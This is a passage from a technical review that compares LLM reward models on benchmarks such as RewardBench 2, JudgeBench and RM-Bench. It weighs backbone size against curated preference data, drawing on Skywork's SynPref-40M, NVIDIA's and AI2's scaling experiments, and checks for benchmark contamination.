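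Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared their models with general language models on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averages 86.2, and the 8B Skywork model averages 80.0. The reward model leads by 9.1 points on knowledge and 1.8 on mathematics, but trails by 14.3 on reasoning and 21.4 on coding, where o3-mini gets every pair right. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of model size. Even in 2025, the 8B model's lead over other open reward models did not extend to every kind of judge.

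### The RewardBench 2 standings

Malik and colleagues also rank the 8B Skywork model first among the models they list for RewardBench 2, with the same score of 84.1. Two versions of LMUnit come next. LMUnit is a generative judge with about 70 billion parameters that checks an answer against written criteria.

| Domain | Skywork V2 8B | LMUnit 72B | LMUnit 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM 70B | Claude Opus 4 |
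|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 84.1 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

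The 8B model leads the 72B LMUnit by 2.0 points overall, and instruction following alone contributes that much. The 8B model scores 11.9 points higher in that domain, a difference of 19 prompts out of 160. Small domains receive extra weight in the overall score, but the lead would still be about 2 points if every prompt counted equally.

LMUnit is better on factuality and on ties. The two LMUnit models and INF-ORM score from 86.2 to 90.6 on ties, all above Skywork's 81.2. Size may not explain the gap, since a 7B model that Malik and colleagues trained on a different mixture of data scored 87.6.

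Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, beats the 8B reward model by 12.2 points on mathematics but trails it by 17.9 on focus. Malik and colleagues prompted each generative model in two ways, to choose the best of four answers or to rate each one separately, and kept the better result. Prompting may still partly explain the general models' low scores on some domains, since their developers did not train them for this task.

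By 2026, other systems had overtaken the 8B Skywork model. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their system, OpenRS, scores 90.7 on RewardBench 2, or 86.1 when it scores each answer separately. OpenRS has a language model identify how two answers differ, write criteria for that pair and compare the answers on each criterion. They didn't train the judge, but they used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to refine the guidelines for writing criteria. Gemma-4-31B's scores of 94.0 and 94.7, mentioned earlier, are higher still.

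These results come from separate papers with different prompts and procedures, so their exact order is uncertain, but they all exceed the 8B model's 84.1. The best also exceed the 86.5 that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report for an experimental 8B version. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists the 8B model as the best reward model with a scalar head, at 84.1 against 76.5 for INF-ORM. It also lists 32-billion-parameter reward models that reason before judging, which score only about 70 to 71.

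The newer systems in the OpenRS and Gemma results may be ahead for reasons other than size. They use newer language models or different ways of judging, and may also use far more compute per answer. For the same reasons, the 8B model's first place in 2025 did not show that size had stopped mattering.

### High scores on RewardBench

The original RewardBench no longer separates good reward models well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open models and found that an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently bring gains on newer benchmarks. The table below is calculated from their results, and its last column is the average over RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both parts of PPE.

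| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 34B | 80.8 | 45.5 | 64.6 |
| FsfairX 8B | 84.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| Skywork 8B v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Skywork 27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

Skywork's 27B model scores 13.5 points higher than Starling on RewardBench and almost 30 points higher on RewardBench 2, but its average on the other five benchmarks is only 1.2 points higher. Gains on RewardBench therefore carried over to its successor, which has similar domains, but mostly not to the other benchmarks.

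ArmoRM scores 5.7 points higher on RewardBench than FsfairX, the model that supplied its backbone. This gain brought it level with a 340-billion-parameter model on that benchmark. ArmoRM also scores 3.6 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench 2, but it scores lower on the other five benchmarks, with the largest loss, 5.6 points, on RMB. Over all seven, FsfairX averages 67.5 and ArmoRM 67.4.

RewardBench can also give similar scores to very different models. INF-ORM and Skywork's V2 8B model are 1.3 points apart on it but 15 points apart on the average of the other five. A near-tie between a small and a large model on RewardBench is poor evidence that they are equally good. Stanford AIMS's *RewardBench*, an entry in a public database of benchmark results, lists the test as saturated. The database's entry for RewardBench 2 lists that test as not saturated, although the highest scores from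 2026 leave limited room for improvement.

Developers can also tune their models to a popular benchmark without training on its questions, for example by using RewardBench scores to choose datasets, training settings or saved versions of a model. Malik and colleagues suspect that this has happened, because RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either test. Among 17 of their own models, the correlation was 0.97. It may be this high partly because the models varied widely in quality, since the team deliberately trained some on reversed labels.

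### Why these tables cannot isolate size

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench came directly or indirectly from the same base model or used very similar training data. For example, *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that URM extends one of Skywork's earlier models. GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 23rd in the September 2025 ranking given in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, one place above ArmoRM. Liu, Zeng and colleagues include the GRM series among the models that used Skywork's data.

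If Skywork's data happen to suit RewardBench, all these models benefit. The high scores of several small models may then reflect their shared dataset rather than provide independent evidence that small backbones are sufficient.

INF-ORM belongs to the same group. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), its training data have the same origins as those of Skywork's earlier 8B model. Both models also have Llama 3.1 backbones, so comparing them is more informative than most comparisons. INF-ORM scores higher on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 4.7 points. This is some evidence that size helps, but INF-ORM also uses a different loss function, so the comparison isn't controlled.

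The new Skywork 8B model has the same backbone and Bradley-Terry loss as the earlier one, but it was trained on 26 million pairs instead of 80,000. Its average is 16.7 points higher, which puts it 12.0 points ahead of INF-ORM, whereas the earlier model of the same size was 4.7 points behind. The training data are the most likely cause, although the training settings also changed.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues labelled some of their data with language models that did not exist when INF-ORM came out in 2024, so a comparison between a small model from 2025 and a large one from 2024 also reflects a year of progress in labelling. These tables also include few large models, probably because they cost so much to train, so the "best 70B model" may be well short of what a 70B backbone can achieve.

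Backbones of equal size can give different results. In the V2 series, the 8B model built on Qwen3 averages 79.3, 6.5 points below the one built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the same data. Small changes between releases also affect scores. Skywork's first 8B model scored 71.8 on RM-Bench, and the second version scored 64.7 with the same backbone. Since two releases from one developer can differ by 7 points, a gap of 2 or 3 points between developers is hard to attribute to any particular cause.

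None of this matters much to a developer choosing between existing models. If the 8B Skywork model scores higher than INF-ORM on the relevant tests and needs about a ninth of the compute, it is the better choice whatever the reason. The reason matters much more to a developer deciding which backbone to train, who would use the same data at either size. The tables include no 70-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ruled out training one because of the cost of training and deployment, though they acknowledged that larger backbones bring greater gains.

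## The same training data on backbones of different sizes

With the same preference data and training recipe, a larger backbone nearly always gives a better reward model. In the experiments below, doubling the backbone's size added 0.2 to 6 points, depending on the data, the test and the model family. Switching to a different backbone of the same size can change the score just as much.

### NVIDIA's backbones from 7B to 72B

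In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct as the backbone of a reward model for training NVIDIA's reasoning models. They trained each size with a scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of the pairs came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In the rest, the rejected answer was a stronger language model's response to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the preferred answer was a weaker model's response to the real prompt. This should discourage a reward model from judging answers by their polish.

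| Backbone | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 | 91.98 | 8.02% |
| 14B | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 93.22 | 6.78% |
| 32B | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 93.56 | 6.44% |
| 72B | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 95.15 | 4.85% |

The average score rises by only 3.2 points from 7B to 72B, but the 7B model had only 8 points left to gain, so the error rate falls by about 40%. Hard chat gains the most points, 4.6, but the 72B model still makes more than two-thirds as many errors there as the 7B model, compared with little more than a third as many on reasoning.

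The average score rises by 1.2 points from 7B to 14B, 0.3 from 14B to 32B and 1.6 from 32B to 72B. Each average has a sampling error of about half a point, so the middle step could be noise, but the overall gain is too large for that. The scores show no sign that the benefit of size ends by 72B. However, Wang, Lee and colleagues give only one result per size, and the training settings they list are for the 72B model. If they used the same settings throughout, the smaller models may have done slightly worse than they could have.

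They also report that the smaller reward models gave more weight to an answer's style than to its quality. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, but Skywork's results on RM-Bench allow a more direct check.

### Skywork's backbones from 0.6B to 8B

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained seven models on the same 26 million pairs, four with Qwen3 backbones and three with Llama ones. The sizes are not evenly spaced, so the fairest comparison is the gain per doubling. For scores $S_1$ and $S_2$ at sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$, this is

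$$\text{gain per doubling} = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | Gain over the next smaller | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

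Each doubling of backbone size adds less than the one before with Qwen3, whereas the gain per doubling roughly doubles with Llama as the backbones get larger. The 8B Llama backbone is from Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones are from Llama 3.2, so the model version changed along with the size. The training settings are a less likely cause of the larger gain, because the final runs all used the same learning rate and batch size, and the 8B Qwen3 model shows no similar jump.

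Scores on individual benchmarks follow the trend less closely. On JudgeBench, the Qwen3 models score 67.6, 72.9, 69.5 and 73.4, from smallest to largest. The test is small, so the dip at 4B is probably noise. Size matters most on RewardBench 2, where the Qwen3 score rises by 16.9 points between 0.6B and 8B, compared with 5 to 9 points on each of the other six benchmarks.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain | Llama 1B | 3B | 8B | Gain |
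|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 67.7 | 81.2 | 38.1 |
| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 21.6 | 60.9 | 76.2 | 84.6 | 23.7 |
| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 9.1 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 9.6 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 9.1 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 66.2 | 20.6 |
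| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 5.4 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 18.0 |

Ties and factuality together account for about 60% of the overall gain with Qwen3 and just over half with Llama. Factuality probably depends on size because a larger backbone has stored more facts to check an answer against.

Ties are harder to explain. Suppose a reward model scores answers to a question asking for a colour of the rainbow, and gives 5.0 to "red", 2.0 to "green" and 1.5 to "brown". Both correct answers outrank the wrong one, but the gap between them is 3.0, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.5, so the model fails the part of the test that compares the two gaps. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train the model to give equally good answers equal scores, because every training pair has a winner. A larger backbone may give "red" and "green" closer scores because its features represent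 them as the same kind of answer.

The domains that benefit least from a larger backbone differ between the two families. The 0.6B Qwen3 model already scores 71.6 on mathematics, more than the 3B Llama model, so larger Qwen3 backbones have less room to improve. Llama's instruction-following score does not improve from 1B to 3B, then rises 20.6 points from 3B to 8B. That rise accounts for more than a third of the improvement between the 3B and 8B Llama models on this benchmark.

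Results on RM-Bench support NVIDIA's observation about style. On the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the Qwen3 models score 54.8, 59.7, 67.9 and 70.1, from smallest to largest. On the easy ones, all four score between 90 and 93. The smallest model is little better than guessing when style and correctness conflict, even after training on 26 million carefully selected pairs. The Llama models improve more with size on the hard comparisons, from 57.8 at 1B to 86.5 at 8B.

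### AI2's 8B and 70B models

Malik and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), trained reward models at 8B and 70B. Their results include three matched pairs of models, two on AI2's Tulu backbones and one on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tulu SFT is AI2's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. They trained on the Tulu mix, 270,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o, with or without 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork's earlier dataset. The last six columns give the 70B model's lead over the 8B model on each domain of RewardBench 2.

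| Backbone and data | 8B | 70B | Factuality | Instruction following | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | 72.8 | 76.1 | +7.0 | −2.5 | +8.2 | −1.2 | −4.2 | +11.9 |
| Tulu SFT, both datasets | 68.2 | 72.2 | +7.5 | −1.9 | +9.9 | −2.9 | −11.1 | +22.5 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu mix only | 63.5 | 66.2 | +5.3 | −3.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | −8.1 | +17.0 |

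The overall gains of 3.3, 4.0 and 2.7 points amount to about one point per doubling of backbone size. They close between 7% and 13% of the gap between the 8B models' scores and a perfect score, much less than the 40% reduction in errors that NVIDIA found on RewardBench over a similar range of sizes.

Most of the 70B models' advantage comes from the Ties domain. Averaged over the other five domains, they lead by 1.5 points in the first pair and 0.3 in the second, and trail by 0.1 in the third. They are consistently better at factuality and mathematics, but worse at instruction following and focus.

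These losses may reflect less thorough tuning at 70B rather than a true effect of size. Malik and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths at 8B and list the best model for each backbone and dataset. At 70B they ran only selected settings, because they had already searched for good ones at 8B. With one learning rate, a second pass through the Tulu mix raised the 8B Tulu model's score from 60.0 to 63.5, a bigger gain than moving to 70B brought. The 70B models might have done better with equal tuning, so the comparison probably understates what size can add.

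### Objective and subjective preferences

A larger backbone might help most when one answer is objectively correct. The WorldPM project (2025) studied how preference learning changes with scale, training a 72B Qwen2.5 model on some 15 million preference examples. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, it found that results improved with scale for objective preferences but not for subjective ones.

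Their own models fit only part of that description. Size helps more on objective questions, but it clearly helps on subjective ones too. Between 0.6B and 8B, the Qwen3 models gain 6.8 points on PPE's correctness questions, which have checkable answers, and 5.3 on its votes from ordinary users. The Llama models gain 16.0 and 10.7 between 1B and 8B.

A reward model for individual tastes gives the clearest counter-example to the benefit of size. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe a model called VRF, which scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ for a particular user $u$:

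$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the $K$ scores $\phi_k$, which might represent qualities such as brevity or formality. Each user has their own weights $w_{u,k}$, which add up to 1. ArmoRM combines its objectives in a similar way, but its weights depend on the prompt. VRF estimates a user's weights from a few of their earlier choices, and treats the estimate as less certain when there are fewer choices or they are inconsistent.

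Lee and colleagues tested four backbones on PRISM, a dataset in which crowdworkers talked with language models and rated the answers. They trained each Qwen3 backbone with rank-16 LoRA and the same settings.

| Backbone | Accuracy | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 60.94% | 81 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.86% | 131 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.51% | 288 minutes | 75 minutes |
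| Qwen3 8B | 61.64% | 447 minutes | 117 minutes |

The 8B model scores only 0.7 points higher than the 0.6B model, or about 0.2 points per doubling in size, and takes 5.5 times as long to train. Lee and colleagues suggest that VRF's shared scores and handling of uncertainty make up for a small backbone. They varied backbone size only for VRF and only on PRISM, so other explanations are possible.

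PRISM leaves little room for any model to improve, which may hide the advantage of a larger backbone. In the main comparison, an untrained 0.6B model scores 54.8%, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model 60.1% and the best personalised model 61.8%. The training set may also be too small for a larger backbone to show an advantage, since its 623 users supplied about nine pairs each, fewer than 6,000 in total.

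The LoRA settings may also have limited the larger models' performance. VRF's 61.8% in the main comparison came from a fully tuned 0.6B backbone, which matched the 8B LoRA model and beat the 0.6B LoRA model by 0.9 points. On this dataset, the training method mattered about as much as a thirteenfold increase in size. VRF's results are good evidence that a small backbone is enough for PRISM, but weak evidence about whether one is enough for reward models trained on more data.

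### The kind of backbone

The 6.5-point gap between Skywork's 8B Llama and Qwen3 models is larger than Qwen3's gain from 1.7B to 8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained backbones outside the main series on their curated data.

| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8 |

The 1B Gemma 3 model scores higher than the 7B Qwen2.5 model. The benefit of size also differs between generations of Gemma. Going from 2B to 9B adds 8.8 points with Gemma 2, while going from 1B to 4B adds only 0.8 with Gemma 3. This may be because the 4B Gemma 3 backbone was not instruction-tuned, as only the 1B backbone's name has the suffix for an instruction-tuned version. If so, the comparison understates the effect of size.

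Instruction tuning the backbone can make a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same two datasets. The plain pretrained version scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, AI2's Tulu SFT version 68.2 and Meta's Instruct version 72.8. The 7.9-point gap between the pretrained and Instruct versions is more than twice the gain from using the 70B Instruct backbone instead of the 8B one. The 8B Instruct model also scored slightly higher than the 70B Tulu SFT model (72.2).

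No model family is best on every dataset. With AI2's training data, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scores 73.3 on RewardBench 2, slightly above Llama 8B Instruct at 72.8. With Skywork's data, Llama 8B scores 84.1 and Qwen2.5 7B scores 67.2. The Qwen model trained on AI2's data comes within a point of the 70B Llama model in the ties domain.

Newer backbones are not reliably better either. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B scored 91.72 on RewardBench in non-thinking mode, where it answers without first writing out its reasoning. This was lower than the older Qwen2.5 14B, at 93.22, and even Qwen2.5 7B, at 91.98. They suggest that Qwen3's developers optimised it more for mathematics and code than for human preferences. But Qwen3 trails Qwen2.5 by 2.1 points on the reasoning section, which is all mathematics and code, and leads by 0.2 points on hard chat. In Skywork's data, the newer generation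 did better, with Qwen3 8B averaging 79.3 and Qwen2.5 7B 75.4.

In thinking mode, Qwen3 14B scored only 46.38, and 29.1 on the chat section, where guessing would score 50. A weak backbone would score near 50, so the low score more likely comes from a mismatch between the thinking format and the training data. Wang, Lee and colleagues also suspected this mismatch.

Earlier preference training doesn't guarantee a better result. The reward model that started from WorldPM did better early in training than the one that started from plain Qwen2.5 72B, but it finished at 94.08, compared with 95.15. Most of the difference came from hard chat, where it scored 86.4 and the plain version scored 89.7. Each was run once, so the 1.1-point gap is only modest evidence against starting from WorldPM, but the final scores show no sign of a benefit.

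### No large backbone on Skywork's data

None of these experiments combines a large backbone with a large dataset. NVIDIA trained a 72B reward model on 82,000 pairs, and AI2 trained 70B models on up to 350,000. Skywork used 26 million pairs, but its largest backbone was 8B in the main series and 9B in the additional tests. A larger backbone might make better use of that much data, or the data might make up for most of what a small backbone lacks.

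Skywork's two series give very different forecasts for a 70B model. If Qwen3 kept gaining 1.5 points per doubling beyond 8B, a 70B version would average about 84.0, still below the 85.8 of the existing 8B Llama model, and it would score lower if the gains kept shrinking. If Llama kept its latest gain of 6.1 points per doubling, a 70B version would average about 105, which is impossible, so its gains have to slow down. How much a larger Llama model would improve on the 8B one depends on how soon that happens, and only training a larger Llama backbone on the same pairs would measure the difference.

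## Better preference data on a fixed backbone

Better training data can improve a small reward model more than a larger backbone does. Replacing the 80,000 preference pairs used to train Skywork's earlier 8B model with 26 million curated ones added 12.3 points on RewardBench 2. In AI2's experiments, moving from 8B to 70B added at most 4.0 points. However, Skywork labeled its data partly with much larger language models, which probably account for some of the 8B model's performance.

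### How Skywork built its dataset

Liu, Zeng and colleagues built SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, which also supplied many of the original labels. The researchers needed to find the reliable labels without checking every pair by hand.

The first stage covered up to a million pairs and began with Skywork's earlier set of 80,000. For each pair, language models described the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how an annotator should decide. Human annotators then checked pairs using these descriptions, search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs they verified formed a "gold" set for testing, and pairs labelled by language models formed a "silver" set for training.

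Eight rounds followed, each with three steps. The researchers first trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. They then searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to the gold pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer the annotators chose, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

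where the brackets mean rounding up. At a confidence of 0.7, 8 × 0.3 is 2.4, so the rule retrieves 3 pairs. At 0.95 it retrieves 1. An error always retrieves 8, however narrow it was. Similarity depends on the prompt and the description of the task, not on the two answers.

In the third step, a group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs with the annotators' decisions. Each model judged a pair several times, and the researchers combined the votes within each model and then across models.

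Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, the annotations cost between about $8,000 and $82,000. Labelling by language models cost extra.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. The best reward model from the first stage scored both answers in each pair, and language models judged the pairs where its scores disagreed with the original label. The filter kept a pair if either the first reward model or the language models agreed with the label, and a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, agreed too. About 26 million pairs passed and 14 million failed.

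To test the filter, Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people judge a random sample of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept. For pairs it marked as wrong, they agreed with the reversed label 92% of the time. With Skywork's earlier 8B reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

### What each step added

More data did not help without curation. A reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs was no better than the seed model, which was trained only on the initial set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and one on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for the best single dataset.

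The whole process took months, so the researchers tested its parts only in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points, and human curation added 2.3 points over the seed model.

The gain from human curation depended on how much help the annotators had.

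| Annotators' help | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new annotation | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With descriptions by language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation may only reflect differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to explain that way. "Human curation" here therefore means people working with search engines and strong language models, and the results give little reason to expect much from people working alone.

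A longer comparison covered all eight rounds. In two of the versions, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that had failed the filter and added those pairs to the training data. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, excluding RewardBench 2.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
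| Automatic filtering | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Automatic filtering, plus swapped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit human guidance with 8 to 9 points by the last round, which holds only for the versions with swapped pairs. Without them, the gap is 4.8 points. Swapping added 4.0 points under human guidance and 0.3 with automatic filtering. A likely reason is that the human-guided process was better at finding wrong labels. The experimental 8B model, which also trained on swapped pairs, averages 88.6 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version.

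In a training run on an early curated mixture of 16 million pairs, the 8B model passed the earlier 70B model, INF-ORM, after seeing 1.8% of the data, or roughly 290,000 pairs. INF-ORM averages about 73 on six benchmarks, and Skywork's previous 8B model, trained on 80,000 pairs, averages 68.7. Quality therefore seems to matter more here than quantity. But the 290,000 pairs came from the full curation process, so a developer could not have produced them for 1.8% of the cost.

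Better data may also help some backbones more than others. GRM, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, averages 66.3 over the seven benchmarks, while the same backbone trained on Skywork's curated data averages 74.0. This 7.7-point gain is less than half the 16.7 points the 8B Llama model gained over its predecessor. If small backbones generally benefit less, good data can't fully replace size. Two comparisons are too few to establish this, and GRM's developers also used a different training method.

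### Judgement passed down from larger models

SynPref-40M trains an 8B reward model on the judgements of much larger models, which wrote some of the descriptions, helped the annotators and labelled pairs directly. The early labellers included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In the final stage, the researchers added newer systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both with web search, and replaced the weaker open models with larger ones, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

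Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how well all these labellers would do as a single judge by combining their votes.

| Benchmark | Skywork V2 8B | Combined labellers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| PPE, user preferences | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.8 | 86.0 |

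The 8B model nearly matches the combined labellers on average, but trails them by 6 to 8 points on the two benchmarks that consist entirely of questions with checkable answers. We would expect this pattern if the 8B model had learned the large models' general preferences but not their ability to solve hard problems. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the process as "distilling knowledge from LLMs".

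If distilling language models' labels were enough to explain the result, automatic filtering should have worked much better than it did. The human examples seem to have improved the language models' labelling. On pairs from the gold set, language models alone agreed with the human label 75% of the time for objective questions and 63% for subjective ones. The complete method, with human guidance and retrieved examples, raised this to 93% and 84%. Annotators without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%. However, the original annotators had used language models to produce the gold labels, so this comparison may favour methods that also use language models.

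Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the limited ability of the language models then available as judges may also have contributed to the weak result for automatic filtering. They could not afford to use the latest reasoning models throughout. Repeating the 0.1-point experiment with the final group of labellers would show whether stronger models still need human examples.

Another concern is that a reward model trained on language models' judgements may do well on tests that use similar judgements as answers. RMB's labels, for example, come from GPT-4. In an internal test against human preferences, the 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the 8B model learned to do more than imitate those two labellers, but the same team produced the test and the training data, so both may share the same annotation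 standards.

The choice of pairs may also raise benchmark scores. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that many benchmark pairs also have a clear winner. Training on these pairs may help less when reasonable people disagree about which answer is better.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

Skywork removed 4,957 of the 80,000 pairs in its earlier dataset after finding that they shared substantial runs of text with prompts in the RewardBench benchmark. All of the removed pairs came from the public dataset magpie-ultra. The revised dataset is called v0.2.

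The overlap doesn't seem to have raised Skywork's RewardBench scores. After the revision, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. The 8B model lost 7.1 points on RM-Bench, but the removed pairs overlapped with RewardBench, and the 27B model lost only 0.9. Random variation between training runs could have hidden a small effect. Models that other developers built on the first version may still carry the overlap. URM appears to be one of them, because its starting model has the first version's score of 92.5.

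For SynPref-40M, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with an opening prompt from any of the benchmarks. They later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and a large Qwen3 model that examined the matches found no real contamination among the newly flagged pairs. These checks make direct copying an unlikely explanation for the 8B model's scores, but they could miss reworded questions.

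The 8B model beats INF-ORM on RewardBench 2. This is further evidence against copying, because most of that test's prompts were unpublished and SynPref-40M came from public datasets.

Training data can also resemble a benchmark without sharing any text with it. PPE's user preferences come from Chatbot Arena. Among the reward models trained on a single dataset, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored highest on PPE, at 69.4, but averaged only 61.7 over all seven benchmarks. Learning the tastes of Chatbot Arena's users is useful to a developer who serves similar people, but a high PPE score may then be weaker evidence of how well the model predicts other users' preferences.

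### What other researchers can check

Skywork has released its reward models, so other researchers can test them on new questions, but they can't easily check the training data or repeat the ablations. SynPref-40M's source pairs are public, but a search found no public release of the curated labels and no independent reproduction, though either may exist. Readers asked for the dataset on the Hugging Face page where Liu, Zeng and colleagues announced the paper, and a May 2026 copy of the page shows no reply. The ICLR machine-learning conference accepted the work in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, but peer reviewers would not normally rebuild a dataset of this size.

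Smaller open datasets are easier to study. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 human-annotated samples, under a licence that permits reuse. A reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on this dataset averaged 68.2, far below their own model but close to the best result from the other public datasets.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) provides some independent support for curating public preference data. The researchers used FsfairX to check five open datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. FsfairX also makes mistakes, so not every disagreement is a wrong label. The researchers then built a mixture of the five datasets that was 30% smaller than the best single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They trained language models directly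 with DPO, so their results support selecting preference data in general but don't test Skywork's method or its effect on reward models.

### RAGferee: 4,000 pairs for one task

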